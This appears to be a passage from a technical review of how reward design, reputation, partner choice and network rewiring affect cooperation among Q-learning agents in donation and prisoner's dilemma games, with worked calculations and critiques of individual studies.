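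The limit is not very sensitive to patience. It falls to about 4.2 at γ = 0.9, which still allows groups of four, and to 3.9 at γ = 0.7, which allows groups of three. Slower recovery raises the limit, because the damage from one defection lasts longer. If full cooperation restored the environment only half the time, the researchers' more general formula would give a limit just below 6, so groups of five could also cooperate.

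Small groups have this effect only because the environment changes. If r_A and r_B were equal, the condition would become k < r_A, and an agent would then get back more than it contributed, so there would be no dilemma.

The formula also leaves out how many groups each agent belongs to, which affects how soon agents learn to cooperate. Geng and colleagues compared networks of three-agent groups in which each agent belonged to two, four or eight groups, and cooperation developed sooner when agents belonged to fewer groups. These agents average over fewer games in each update, and the extra sampling noise helps them leave universal defection.

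## Does a wider reward produce full cooperation?

If agents defect because their reward leaves out the benefit to others, adding that benefit should make them cooperate. By the earlier calculation, cooperation in the running example (b = 1.1, c = 0.1, four neighbours) requires about 27% of an agent's reward to come from its neighbours' mean payoff, or 99.6% from the population's. Most experiments widen the reward only as far as the neighbourhood. One such design produces full cooperation on a lattice, while several others increase cooperation without making it universal. Some designs that appear to widen the reward include no other agent's payoff.

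### Neighbours' payoffs, weighted by reputation

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of cooperation*, gave each of 10,000 lattice agents a reputation between 0 and 1. It rises by a fixed step when the agent cooperates and falls by the same step when it defects. The agent learns from this reward:

reward = (1 − r) × own payoff + r × neighbours' mean payoff

Here r is the average reputation of the agent's four neighbours. An agent learns almost entirely from its own payoff when its neighbours have bad reputations, and mostly from their payoffs when they have good ones. Its state is the number of cooperators among itself and its neighbours, from zero to five, so its table has six rows. The game is a donation game with b = 1 + c, and the learning rate, discount factor and exploration rate are the usual 0.1, 0.9 and 0.01.

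The population could reach full cooperation at every cost up to c = 0.42, whatever the size of the reputation step. At c = 0.47, some runs ended with about 80% of agents cooperating and others with almost none. At higher costs, every run ended in defection.

The range up to 0.42 includes the running example's payoffs. At those values, Sheng and colleagues' learners, which were rewarded only with their own payoffs, cooperated just 29% of the time. Those learners had a more detailed table, so the wider reward is much more likely than the state to have caused full cooperation.

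The arithmetic supports this. With b = 1 + c, the earlier threshold for neighbours' payoffs means that cooperating raises the agent's reward when

r > 4c / (1 + 5c)

The threshold is 0.27 at c = 0.1 and 0.54 at c = 0.42. Initial reputations are random and average 0.5, so at c = 0.1 the typical agent gains from cooperating right away. When c is above one third, the threshold exceeds 0.5 and the typical agent starts with a reason to defect.

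Cooperation then depends on clusters. If established cooperators have a reputation of 1 and established defectors have 0, an agent at c = 0.42 needs three cooperating neighbours for cooperating to bring a higher reward than defecting. A cooperator on the straight edge of a cluster has three, but one at a corner has only two, and an isolated one has none.

The time course fits this account. Near the critical cost, cooperation first collapsed almost completely and recovered only after about 100,000 rounds, as the surviving clusters grew. At c = 0.47, this growth took tens of millions of rounds. Early cooperation is therefore a poor guide to the final level in these populations, and a run stopped after 50,000 rounds could look like a failure.

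Zhao and colleagues write that reputation works here without directly rewarding cooperation, because the game's payoffs stay the same. But a Q-learner responds only to the reward in its update rule, and that reward now includes its neighbours' earnings. Their theory compares only immediate rewards, with no later reciprocity, and still predicts a transition close to c = 0.45. However, it has an adjustable parameter for how sharply agents respond to differences in reward, so the close match is weaker evidence than it looks.

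The reward is also wide only where agents already cooperate. If nearly everyone defects, r is close to zero and each agent again learns from its own payoff, so universal defection can persist. Cooperation also depends on the learning settings, and at c = 0.42 it emerged only with a low learning rate and a high discount factor.

### A reward for the agent's own reputation

Du, Li and colleagues, in *Shaping the learning signal in a combined Q-learning rule*, also combined payoff with reputation on a lattice, but they used the agent's own reputation:

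reward = (1 − β) × own payoff + β × own reputation

This reward does not include neighbours' payoffs. The game is the weak prisoner's dilemma (R = 1, P = S = 0), and the researchers scale each agent's total payoff to between 0 and 1 by dividing it by 4T, the most an agent could earn. Reputation changes by 0.01 with each action. The state is self-regarding, and all Q-values start at zero.

Cooperation rose with β at every level of temptation. In one set of runs with T = 1.05, the lattice was a shifting mixture of cooperators and defectors at β = 0. At β = 0.5, cooperators formed larger groups, with small clusters of defectors among them. At β = 1, only scattered defectors remained. Even if every agent had learned to cooperate, exploration would leave about one cell in 200 defecting at any moment, so the scattered defectors do not rule out full cooperation.

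A simple calculation suggests why the intermediate weights fall short. Take an agent with a perfect reputation whose four neighbours all cooperate. If it defects once, its scaled payoff rises from 1/1.05 to 1, a gain of about 0.048. Its reputation falls by 0.01 and recovers the next time it cooperates. Defecting once therefore pays unless

0.01β > 0.048(1 − β), or β > 0.83

At β = 0.5, an agent among cooperators still does better by defecting occasionally. Above β = 0.83, it does better by always cooperating, but its payoff from the game then makes up less than a fifth of its reward.

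At β = 1, there is no longer a social dilemma. Each agent earns more by cooperating than by defecting, and its neighbours cannot affect its reward or state. The researchers attribute the growth of cooperation to stronger network reciprocity, but this cannot be right at β = 1, because each agent is learning alone.

The benefit of reputation disappeared when the learning rate was close to zero or the discount factor close to one. Du and colleagues suggest that expectations about the distant future then hide the immediate advantage of a good reputation. This is plausible because, at γ = 0.95, a steady reward of 1 produces a Q-value of 20, while one defection from a perfect reputation causes a loss of at most 0.01.

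### Sharing neighbours' payoffs without reputation

Other experiments add neighbours' payoffs directly to the reward. In *Incorporating social payoff into reinforcement learning promotes cooperation*, Fan, Song and colleagues kept the self-regarding state and added a social payoff to the reward, which increased cooperation. The agents still observed nothing about their neighbours' actions, so better observation cannot explain the improvement.

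Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Interaction state Q-learning promotes cooperation in the spatial prisoner's dilemma game*, gave agents on a lattice information about their neighbours' actions and payoffs. The neighbours' actions formed the state. Sharing payoff information raised cooperation significantly, but at some strengths of sharing the agents settled into a chessboard pattern of alternating cooperators and defectors, which gives a cooperation level of 0.5 if the pattern is perfect.

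A wider reward can make such a pattern stable in the weak prisoner's dilemma. Suppose T = 1.5, each agent's payoff is the sum over its four games, and a share w of its reward comes from its neighbours' mean payoff.

- **Four defecting neighbours:** The agent earns nothing from either action. If it cooperates, each neighbour gains 1.5, so cooperation is better for any w above zero.
- **Four cooperating neighbours:** Defecting raises the agent's own payoff by 2 and lowers each neighbour's by 1. Defection is better if 2(1 − w) is greater than w, which means any w below two thirds.

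For any share between zero and two thirds, an agent does best to cooperate when its four neighbours defect and to defect when they all cooperate. If cooperators and defectors alternate like the squares of a chessboard, no agent can gain by switching alone, even though each pair of neighbours earns 1.5 in total instead of the 2 it would earn under full cooperation. The donation game does not have this problem, because switching changes an agent's reward by the same amount whatever its neighbours do.

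Giving others too much weight can also lead to bad outcomes in some games. *Selfishness, fraternity, and other-regarding preference in spatial evolutionary games* (2011) reports that when players care only about their co-players' income, the population can end in a state resembling the tragedy of the commons, which the paper calls the "lovers' dilemma". Players in that study choose by comparing immediate payoffs instead of by Q-learning. The donation game doesn't have this problem, because helping a neighbour always raises the combined payoff.

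### "Global" players who look only at their neighbourhood

In *Local and global stimuli in reinforcement learning*, Jia, Guo and colleagues (2021) compared local players, who responded to their own performance, with global players, who responded to the performance of their whole neighbourhood. In spatial social dilemmas, the global players were decisive in securing cooperation, which the local players failed to do.

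Two details limit how much this experiment supports the first view. "Global" here means the neighbourhood, not the population, so the experiment does not test a global reward as the rest of this literature uses the term. The players also follow the Bush–Mosteller rule instead of Q-learning, so they compare each result with an aspiration level rather than with the other action.

A wider reward has a different effect under that rule. Suppose a single agent defects among cooperators in the running example, and the aspiration level is 0.9. The defector earns 1.1, so a local player is satisfied and becomes more likely to defect again. Its four neighbours earn only 0.725 each, so a global player is dissatisfied and becomes less likely to defect again. Inside a fully cooperative area everyone earns 1.0, so both types are satisfied and keep cooperating.

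The neighbourhood signal thus discourages a defector by giving it a poor result, even if cooperating would not have improved its own payoff. Jia and colleagues also found that global players drew stronger conditional cooperation from those around them, and that cooperative clusters had firmer boundaries. The requirement is stricter for Q-learners, because a wider signal has to raise the value of cooperation above that of defection.

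### An imagined partner and a public record

Orzan, Acar and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent Cooperation under Uncertain Incentive Alignment*, tested tabular Q-learners that were not arranged in a network. They drew two agents at random from a pool of ten, had them play 200 rounds of an extended public goods game, then drew another pair. In each round, a player either keeps four coins or contributes them to a shared pool, which is multiplied by a factor f.

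The factor f varied between 0.5 and 3.5, and the agents could see it. At f = 3.5, contributing also raises the contributor's own payoff, and the agents learned to cooperate. At f = 1.5, the game is a donation game with benefit b = 3 and cost c = 1, with 4 added to each player's payoff. In that game, agents that learned from their own payoff quickly settled into defection.

The researchers then changed the reward to

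reward = 0.1 × payoff from the game + 0.9 × payoff from imagined self-play

In imagined self-play, the agent works out what it would earn against a copy of itself. Average cooperation at f = 1.5 rose to 0.51, with a standard deviation of 0.21.

This is a modest result for a reward that gives the real game a weight of only 10%. This may be because the imagined moves in the formula come from the agent's current policy, not from the action it has just tried. Suppose both players normally cooperate, so the imagined payoff is 6. If the agent cooperates, its reward is 0.1 × 6 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.0. If it tries defecting, the imagined payoff is still 6, so its reward rises to 0.1 × 7 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.1.

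Under the new reward, defection is still better, but by 0.1 instead of 1, so its advantage is harder to detect. If each of the ten agents settled on one action by chance, average cooperation would be 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.16, which is not far from what the researchers measured.

A separate experiment produced more cooperation with the ordinary reward, where agents learn only from their own payoffs. Each agent had a good or bad reputation, which its partner could see. An agent earned a good reputation by cooperating with a partner who had a good one or defecting against a partner who had a bad one. At f = 1.5, the agents soon cooperated and continued to do so.

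That result counts against the idea that full cooperation needs a wider reward. It is also hard to explain from settled Q-values, because the table has rows for the partner's reputation but not for the agent's own. The Q-value of defection should therefore still exceed that of cooperation by c, as it does with the neighbour-counting state.

Orzan and colleagues note that tabular learners in an earlier experiment needed more than reputation to cooperate. They attribute the difference to the smaller gap between the payoffs for mutual cooperation and mutual defection in their own game. The success may therefore depend on the payoffs and the learning procedure.

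### Which designs reach full cooperation

Of the designs in the table, only the first clearly produces full cooperation among Q-learners on a lattice by adding other agents' payoffs to the reward.

| Design | What the agent learns from | What it observes | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Own and neighbours' payoffs, weighted by reputation | Number of cooperators, itself included | Full up to c = 0.42, none at high costs |
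| Du and colleagues | Own payoff and own reputation | Own last action | Rises with β; scattered defectors at β = 1 |
| Fan and colleagues | Own payoff and a social payoff | Own last action | Raised |
| Yang and colleagues | Own payoff, with information on neighbours' payoffs | Neighbours' actions | Raised; a chessboard at some strengths |
| Orzan and colleagues, imagined self-play | Own payoff, real and imagined | Multiplication factor | About 0.51 at f = 1.5 |
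| Orzan and colleagues, reputation | Own payoff | Multiplication factor and partner's reputation | Stable cooperation at f = 1.5, in random pairs |
| Jia and colleagues | The whole neighbourhood's performance | No Q-table (Bush–Mosteller rule) | Secured by global players |

The first view passes its main test on the lattice. Q-learners with a simple state and ordinary learning settings cooperated fully when their reward gave enough weight to neighbours' payoffs. A cleaner test would use Ku and colleagues' model, keeping this weight fixed within each run and raising it step by step between runs. If this view is right, cooperation in the running example should become full somewhere above a weight of 0.27, whatever the agents' reputations.

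### Why a global reward is hard to learn from

Giving every agent the widest possible reward, the population's total, might remove the incentive to defect.

The difficulty, a form of the credit-assignment problem, is that everyone else's actions change the total too. Its size is easy to estimate for 2,500 agents exploring at ε = 0.01, with the running example's payoffs:

1. **The agent's own effect.** If it cooperates instead of defecting, the total of all agents' average payoffs rises by 1.1 − 0.1 = 1.
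2. **Everyone else's effect.** Suppose the other 2,499 agents have settled policies. Each departs from its policy in 0.5% of rounds, which makes about 12.5 departures per round, with a standard deviation of about 3.5. Each departure changes the total by 1.
3. **Trials needed.** If the agent averages n rewards for each action, the difference between the averages has a standard error of 3.5 × √(2/n). At n = 100 this is 0.5, so the true difference of 1 is two standard errors.
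4. **Time needed.** The agent tries the action it values less about once in 200 rounds, so 100 trials take about 20,000 rounds.

The estimate is slightly pessimistic because by that time the agent has tried its usual action thousands of times and has an accurate average for it. About 50 trials of the other action, or 10,000 rounds, would therefore give the same precision.

Changing the exploration rate hardly helps. If all agents explore half as often, the noise has half the variance and each agent needs half as many trials, but it waits twice as long for each one. For small ε, the time needed is roughly eight rounds multiplied by the number of agents, so a lattice of 10,000 agents would need about 80,000 rounds.

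Even so, 20,000 rounds is only 1% of the 2 million in Ku and colleagues' runs. If exploration were the only source of noise and agents weighted all their experience equally, they could still learn from a global reward, but slowly.

At α = 0.1, however, recent rewards dominate a Q-learner's estimates, so the error stops shrinking after a few dozen updates. For a one-row table with γ = 0, the difference between the two Q-values would keep fluctuating with a standard deviation of about 1.1, larger than the true difference of 1. The wrong action would often have the higher Q-value, however long the agent learned. Lowering α to 0.02 would reduce the standard deviation to about 0.5.

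The other agents are also still learning, which is a more serious problem. Suppose an agent is defecting while 250 others learn to cooperate. The total reward rises by 250, and the agent's value for defection rises with it. Its value for cooperation stays at the old level until the agent explores. With γ = 0 and α = 0.1, it would take about 53 random acts of cooperation, spread over more than 10,000 rounds, to bring the value for cooperation within 1 of the correct one. Until then, the agent keeps defecting because it credits defection with the reward that the others' cooperation produced.

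*Scaling up Energy-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Mission-Oriented Drone Networks* (2026) reports this kind of mistake in simulated drones. The study compares drones that share one reward with drones rewarded for their own actions. The advantage of individual rewards became clearer as the number of drones grew, which the researchers attribute to false Q-value updates under the shared reward. But individual rewards are safer in this setting than in a donation game, because drones that split up a set of tasks have much less reason to exploit one another.

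### What Bagnell and Ng proved

Bagnell and Ng (2005) proved in *On Local Rewards and Scaling Distributed Reinforcement Learning* that any method that learns only from a global reward, including Q-learning, can need many more trials as agents are added. In the worst case, the number of trials grows roughly in proportion to the number of agents.

The proof uses a problem in which each of n agents has one right action and one wrong action, and the global reward is the fraction of agents that chose correctly. The reward can take only n + 1 values, so each trial gives little information about which agents were right. After m trials there are at most (n + 1)^m possible reward sequences, and a learning method can reach at most that many different conclusions. Unless m is large enough, these are too few to cover the 2^n possible assignments of right actions to agents.

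For a near-optimal result, the number of trials must be at least

m ≥ (0.32n − 1.39) / ln(n + 1)

This gives about 14 trials for 250 agents, 102 for 2,500 and 790 for 25,000. The bound for 2,500 agents is far below the 20,000 rounds calculated above because it covers every possible method, including one that plans all the agents' experiments together. Independent Q-learners explore at random, and each interprets the results on its own.

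Bagnell and Ng then showed that local rewards can reduce the required number of trials to one proportional to the logarithm of n, the number of agents. Going from 250 agents to 25,000 would less than double the number of trials. The proof assumes that each agent has a limited number of neighbours, that the learner knows who they are, and that exploration covers every local situation often enough.

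The method in the proof collects every agent's local reward, uses these rewards to estimate how each action affects nearby agents, and then chooses the policy with the highest total reward. In a donation game, it would learn that cooperating lowers an agent's own reward by 0.1 and gives its neighbours 1.1, so it would choose full cooperation. An independent Q-learner given the same local rewards tries to maximise only its own, which leads lattice agents to defect. The proof therefore doesn't support training agents this way.

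In one of the paper's experiments, agents did learn separately from local rewards. They had to keep a ring of computers running, in which a failed machine made its neighbours more likely to fail. Agents using rewards from their neighbourhood learned much faster than agents using the global reward, and the number of examples they needed stayed about the same even with more than 100 machines. The researchers warn that this method may not find the best cooperative solution.

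*Explicit Credit Assignment through Local Rewards and Dependence Graphs* (2026) describes the same trade-off in current multi-agent learning. According to the paper, a global reward encourages cooperation but adds noise that grows with the number of agents. Agents learn faster from local rewards, but their joint behaviour can be poor.

### Difference rewards

A reward can avoid both problems if it includes everything an agent's action changes and little else. Tumer and Agogino (2002), in *Time-Extended Payoffs for Collectives of Autonomous Agents*, call these two requirements "aligned" and "learnable". A reward is aligned if an agent that raises its own reward also raises the global one, and learnable if the agent can readily see how its behaviour affects its reward. On the lattice, an agent's own payoff meets the second requirement but not the first. The population's total payoff is aligned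 but hard to learn from.

Wolpert and Tumer (2001), in *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives*, proposed paying each agent a difference reward:

difference reward = G(actual actions) − G(same actions, with the agent's own replaced by a fixed one)

This reward is the global reward G minus the value G would have if the agent took a fixed action instead. The subtracted value does not depend on what the agent actually does, so subtracting it cannot change which action is better. It does remove much of the noise, because the other agents' actions affect both values. If the fixed action amounts to leaving the agent out, the reward measures how much worse off the group would be without it. The researchers named this reward the Wonderful Life Utility, after Frank Capra's film.

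In the donation game, the noise disappears. Let G be the total of average payoffs and the fixed action be defection. An agent that defects gets 0, because the two terms are the same. An agent that cooperates gets b − c, which is 1 in the running example, whatever the other 2,499 agents do. Two trials, one of each action, are enough to show which is better.

Wolpert and Tumer tested the idea on a version of the bar problem, in which players choose which nights to attend a bar that is dull when empty and unpleasant when crowded. G was the total enjoyment over the week. Each player kept an estimated value for each of seven choices, much like a Q-table with a single row.

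Players rewarded with the total enjoyment did adequately in small groups but worse as the group grew. Group size had much less effect on players given difference rewards. Their results also depended on which fixed action replaced the player's choice when the reward was calculated. An average of the possible choices worked best, and it brought the group rapidly to the optimum when each player attended one night. Using staying at home as the fixed action worked quite well, but not as well as the average.

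Outside simple games, someone has to estimate what would have happened without the agent's action, and the estimate adds noise. *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) tested rewards of this kind on small language models solving mathematics problems together. With three agents, it found no clear advantage over a shared reward. With nine, rewarding each agent for its estimated contribution sped up learning and allowed twice the learning rate. The paper also describes a version that could add more noise than it removed.

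On a lattice, a neighbourhood reward can give an agent the same incentive to cooperate as the population's total payoff, with much less noise. An agent's action changes only five payoffs in the current round, its own and its four neighbours'. If its reward is the sum of those five, switching to cooperation raises both the reward and the population's total by 1. Apart from the agent's own action, the sum depends only on the actions of its four neighbours and the eight agents just beyond them. If those twelve agents have settled policies, their random departures at ε = 0.01 give the sum a standard deviation of only about 0.09, compared with 3.5 for the whole population's total. A single trial of each action would usually be enough for the agent to learn that cooperation earns a higher reward.

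Both rewards require information that the original agents do not have. An agent needs its neighbours' payoffs to compute the five-payoff sum. Computing the difference reward requires knowing b and c, and the result is the same as giving each agent a reward of 1 whenever it cooperates.

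## Can partner choice or built-in reciprocity help when the reward stays local?

On a fixed lattice, an agent that punishes one defecting neighbour also harms the others. Leaving the defector avoids this without requiring a change to the agent's reward. If an agent's own payoffs can be enough for cooperation, as the fourth view holds, letting agents leave should increase cooperation. In most experiments it does, although agents often also need information about partners they have not met.

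### What leaving a defector is worth

Suppose agents play in pairs, with the running example's payoffs (b = 1.1, c = 0.1) and γ = 0.9. Cooperators stay with partners that cooperate and leave those that defect, and one in five of the available partners cooperates. An agent has just cooperated with a defector and lost 0.1. It now has three options:

| What the agent does next | Value from the next round on | Total, including the exploited round |
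|---|---|---|
| Stays and keeps cooperating | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Stays and defects | 0 | −0.1 |
| Leaves and cooperates with new partners | 6.9 | 6.1 |

The 6.9 depends on whom the agent meets. With probability 0.2, the new partner cooperates and the two stay together, which is worth 10. Otherwise the agent loses another 0.1 and leaves again. If V is the value of meeting a new partner, then

V = 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × (−0.1 + 0.9V), which gives V ≈ 6.9

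A permanent defector in the same population earns 1.1 whenever it meets a cooperator, but the cooperator then leaves, so the defector averages 0.22 per round, for a discounted total of 2.2. Only agents that cooperate keep a cooperative partner, so an agent's own return from cooperating includes the rewards from its partner's future cooperation.

With these numbers, cooperating with new partners is better than always defecting only when between about 1% and 90% of the available partners cooperate. Below that range, an agent loses too much while searching for a cooperator. Above it, a defector that loses one victim finds another almost at once.

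Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026), in *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection*, derive a similar condition for learners that directly adjust a single probability of cooperating. Their payoffs are those of a donation game with c added to each. When agents always stay with their partners or always switch, the population ends in defection. When a pair stays together only if both cooperated, a rule called Out-for-Tat, cooperation grows over two-round episodes if

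b × Var > 2c

Here Var is the variance of the agents' cooperation probabilities. In the running example, it must exceed 0.18 for cooperation to grow. If half the agents always cooperate and half always defect, the variance is 0.25, so cooperation grows. If every agent cooperates half the time, average cooperation is the same but the variance is zero. A new partner is then no better or worse than the old one, so losing a partner does an agent no harm.

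The variance cannot exceed 0.25, so the condition requires b to be more than 8c, although the paper gives the limit as 4c. Longer episodes relax this requirement, but Russell and colleagues find that even then the average course of learning stops short of full cooperation.

### Choosing from the whole population

Anastassacos and colleagues started this line of work with a two-part experiment. In one half, agents were paired at random and learned to defect. In the other, each agent saw every other agent's last action and chose whom to play, and the chosen agent could not refuse. Each agent used one neural network to choose partners and another to play, and earned rewards only from the games.

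Cooperation developed in four phases:

1. Agents could not yet choose partners well, so nearly all of them learned to defect.
2. From about episode 2,500, they picked partners that had just cooperated, and mostly exploited them. Cooperators were chosen more often, so they played more games.
3. From about episode 5,000, more agents learned to defect against partners that had defected, and exploitation became less profitable.
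4. After about 15,000 episodes, most games ended in mutual cooperation, and Tit-for-Tat was the most common strategy.

Being chosen often was valuable partly because no payoff was negative. Every payoff of the donation game had 1 added to it, so even an exploited cooperator earned 0. Without the added 1, a popular cooperator would have lost 1 in each game against a defector. Adding a constant makes no difference when everyone plays the same number of games, but here agents who were chosen more often played more games and so received the constant more often.

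After a Tit-for-Tat agent punished a defector, others were less likely to choose it as a partner because its last action was a defection. Unconditional cooperators avoided this penalty and earned more at some stages, but they relied on the Tit-for-Tat agents to limit defection. More exploration sped up the phases but lowered final cooperation. With too little exploration, the population did not become cooperative even in twice as many episodes.

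### Learning when to leave

Leung and Turrini (2024), in *Learning Partner Selection Rules that Sustain Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, tested a weaker form of choice. Their 20 agents could leave a partner but not pick the next one, because the program paired all available agents at random. Each agent's Q-table had four rows, two for deciding whether to stay and two for deciding whether to cooperate. For each decision, the partner's last action determined which row the agent used. Agents could see a new partner's last action even though it came from a game with someone else.

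The payoffs were T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. Agents learned first to defect, then when to leave, and only later to cooperate. Nearly 80% cooperated after 100,000 episodes of 20 rounds each, and cooperation settled at about 85% in longer runs. With random pairing in every round, defection took over.

Out-for-Tat is easier to learn than Tit-for-Tat because it requires no sacrifice. An agent benefits from staying with a cooperator whether it cooperates or defects itself, and it loses nothing by leaving a defector. When Leung and Turrini imposed Out-for-Tat from the start, cooperation rose sooner but ended at a similar level, above 80%. They used Boltzmann exploration and warn that the result might not hold with a fixed exploration rate.

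The paper's one-step update rule does not seem to explain the agents' success. As with a neighbour-counting state, an agent's action cannot affect which row of its Q-table it uses next, and its partner decides whether to leave only after that row is set. The converged values should therefore favour defection. The agents may succeed because their estimates have not converged, or because credit is assigned in a way the stated rule does not capture.

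Leung, Lenaerts and Turrini, in *To Promote Full Cooperation in Social Dilemmas, Agents Need to Unlearn Loyalty*, applied the same idea to a network of 1,000 agents with 30 neighbours on average. Agents used Q-learning only to decide whether to keep or cut a link. They chose whether to cooperate by copying a neighbour, with a probability that rose with the neighbour's payoff advantage.

On a fixed network, defection took over in the prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation rose as agents reconsidered their links more often relative to their actions, and became complete when rewiring was fast enough. This held even for payoffs equivalent to a donation game with b = 2 and c = 1.

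Over 90% of agents learned Out-for-Tat early in the runs. In runs where defection still won, some agents later switched to staying with every neighbour, which the researchers call loyalty. A simpler explanation than loyalty is that an agent surrounded by defectors gains little by leaving one, because it usually ends up with another. When the researchers imposed Out-for-Tat and rewiring was very fast, some defectors ended up in isolated pairs, with no cooperator to copy and no way to cut their only link.

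### Agents that know only their own experience

In each of these designs, agents can see what a stranger did last. Leung, Turrini and colleagues removed that information in *Learning to Cooperate with Minimal Observability* (AAAI 2026). Agents could still choose any partner, but they remembered only each partner's last action against them. They played for the same payoffs as Anastassacos and colleagues' agents and used a two-row Q-table to decide whether to cooperate.

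Mutual cooperation stayed below 20% of games. It rose above 40% when both the chosen agent and the agent that chose it updated their partner-selection networks after each game. Exploitation was still common.

The researchers then let one randomly chosen agent watch each game and remember what both players did. In a population of 30, more than 90% of games now ended in mutual cooperation. An agent watched only about one game per round on average, so it still had far less information than Anastassacos and colleagues' agents.

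With the extra observations, agents chose about 4.3 different partners per episode, compared with about 1.5 when they had only their own experience. Without observers, they often returned to the same partner, which hurt them when that partner changed its strategy. In a population of 50, mutual cooperation fell to about 85%, but adding a second observer per game brought it back above 90%. Raising the exploration rate from 0.01 to 0.05 kept it below 80%, because more agents cooperated unconditionally and defectors could exploit them.

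Son and colleagues found that revealing partners' identities reduced cooperation when agents saw only one past action, so more information about partners does not always help.

### Defecting first and cooperating later

Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026), in *Defection at First Sight*, gave agents no information about new partners. The setting was otherwise close to Leung and Turrini's, with 20 agents, the same payoffs and random re-pairing. The Q-table had seven rows, with separate rows for a first meeting and for later rounds with the same partner.

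These agents also used a different update, which credited each action with everything the agent earned in the rest of the episode instead of using the value of the next row. If a defection drove a partner away, the lost income counted against that defection.

Within about 100 episodes, agents learned to defect at first meetings. They usually stayed with a new partner after that, and much later learned to cooperate with it. From the second round on, most either cooperated unconditionally or played Tit-for-Tat, and many left partners that defected. Cooperation reached about 75% after 5 million episodes and stayed there, whereas agents paired at random defected.

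Initial defection between new partners protects cooperation because agents lose reward when they start a new partnership. An agent that defects against an established cooperator gains T − R = 2. If its partner then leaves, the agent earns P = 1 instead of R = 3 in its first round with a new partner, and this loss of 2 exactly cancels the gain. Any risk that the new partner will keep defecting makes cooperation the better choice.

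This may explain why agents mostly defected in the first two rounds with a new partner when the second round had its own rows in the Q-table. Defecting for two rounds doubles the payoff an agent loses by starting again, from 2 to 4. But the longer initiation uses up rounds that could have been cooperative, and the larger table takes longer to learn. Mutual cooperation reached only about 60% after 10 million episodes.

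Initial defection also limits cooperation in the simpler version. About a quarter of agents still changed partners each round. If nearly all of them defect when they first meet a new partner, cooperation cannot rise much above 75%, even when established pairs always cooperate.

### Rewiring with a separate table for each neighbour

Weng and Lee (2025), in *Q-Learning—Driven Adaptive Rewiring for Cooperative Control in Heterogeneous Networks*, used networks closer to those in the rest of this literature, with up to 100,000 agents, four neighbours per agent on average and a few highly connected hubs. The agents played a donation game with b = 1 + c. The learning rate was 0.1, the discount factor 0.9 and the exploration rate 0.02.

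Each agent kept a separate Q-table for each neighbour, so it could cooperate with one while defecting against another. Each table had three rows, for zero, one or two cooperators in the pair's last round. Agents used a second table to decide when to rewire. At fixed intervals, an agent that had cooperated with a defecting neighbour could cut the link, and the reward for this decision was its payoffs from that neighbour since the last opportunity. It then looked for a new neighbour of its own type. An agent counted as a cooperator if most of its actions were cooperative, and as a defector otherwise.

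When agents could rewire every round, more than 90% of actions were cooperative for most costs up to about 0.18. When they could rewire only every 100 rounds, cooperation fell sharply, especially at costs above 0.15. At one opportunity every 10,000 rounds, cooperation partly recovered at low costs. Weng and Lee suggest that agents quickly escape exploitation when they can rewire every round, and slowly build up good relationships when they can rewire only every 10,000 rounds.

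Rewiring may not explain all of the cooperation. An agent with a separate table for each neighbour is in effect playing several two-player games, and each table's three rows are enough to represent Win-Stay, Lose-Shift. With b = 1 + c and γ = 0.9, that strategy is stable without exploration at any cost below 0.9, even if no links change. The study compared learned rewiring with random rewiring, so it cannot separate the effect of leaving neighbours from the effect of treating them individually.

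Information about strangers also mattered. When agents cut links at random but looked for cooperators to replace them, cooperation was nearly complete with rewiring every round at a cost of 0.18, even though the agents had not learned when to leave a partner.

The paper's account of what the agents learned is less convincing. Its sample Q-table, which it presents as typical of cooperative environments, gives defection the higher value in all three rows. The matching rewiring table favours leaving after mutual cooperation and staying after mutual defection, so an agent with these tables would not sustain cooperation.

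### A learner that estimates its partner's payoff

Reciprocity can also be built into the learner. Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, leave both the reward and the partner unchanged. Their agent learns a Q-function from its own payoff, which gives a value for each combination of its own action and its partner's. It then uses the same function with the roles reversed to estimate what the partner would gain:

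cooperative value = Q(own action, partner's action) + w × Q(partner's predicted action, own action)

A separate model predicts how the partner will respond to each action. The weight w is set in advance.

In a one-shot donation game with a fixed prediction, cooperation has a higher value than defection when w is greater than c/b. The threshold is the same for a reward that includes the partner's payoff. The method keeps the reward local, but the agent no longer maximises only its own return. Morri and colleagues describe the new value as a crude approximation of the two players' combined return.

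The tests of this method used neural networks in two-player games. In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 4, 3, 1 and 0, two agents using the method reached the highest possible total of 6 per round and stayed there. The method also worked when the players had different payoffs, as long as both ranked the outcomes in the same order.

A purely cooperative agent of this kind is easy to exploit. Against a standard self-interested learner, it earned 0.7 per round while its opponent earned 3.7. It was therefore given a second policy that subtracts the partner's estimated value instead of adding it. The agent switches to this policy for a fixed number of rounds when its partner's actions have brought it much less than it expected. With switching, the pair earned a total of 5.99, compared with 2 for two self-interested learners.

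This kind of punishment works well when there is only one possible culprit. Morri and colleagues leave games with more than two players to future work. On a lattice, the switch would again punish innocent neighbours along with the defector.

### What each method adds to the local payoff

The cooperation levels below are not directly comparable, because some studies count individual actions and others count games in which both players cooperated.

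| Study | New option | Information beyond the agent's own payoff | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anastassacos and colleagues | Choose any partner | Every agent's last action | Most games |
| Leung and Turrini | Leave for a random partner | The current partner's last action, including towards others | About 85% |
| Leung and colleagues, rewiring | Replace a neighbour | Neighbours' actions, and their payoffs when copying | Full with fast rewiring |
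| Leung and colleagues, own experience only | Choose any partner | Each agent's last action towards the chooser | Below 20%, or above 40% if both partners update |
| Leung and colleagues, one observer | Choose any partner | The same, plus both actions in games the agent watches | Above 90% |
| Russell and colleagues, no prior information | Leave for a random partner | The current partner's last action and whether the pair has met before | About 75% |
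| Weng and Lee, rewiring | Replace a neighbour and treat each one separately | Both actions on each link, and whether possible neighbours mostly cooperate | Above 90% at most costs up to 0.18 |
| Morri and colleagues | None | The partner's actions, a model of its responses, and an assumption that its payoffs resemble the agent's own | Highest possible total, two players |

### Do these methods change the game?

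A sceptic could accept all these results and still argue that they don't apply to fixed networks. When agents can leave, defectors risk losing partners, which cannot happen on Ku and colleagues' lattice. The results would then identify something fixed networks lack, but would not show that learners can cooperate on them.

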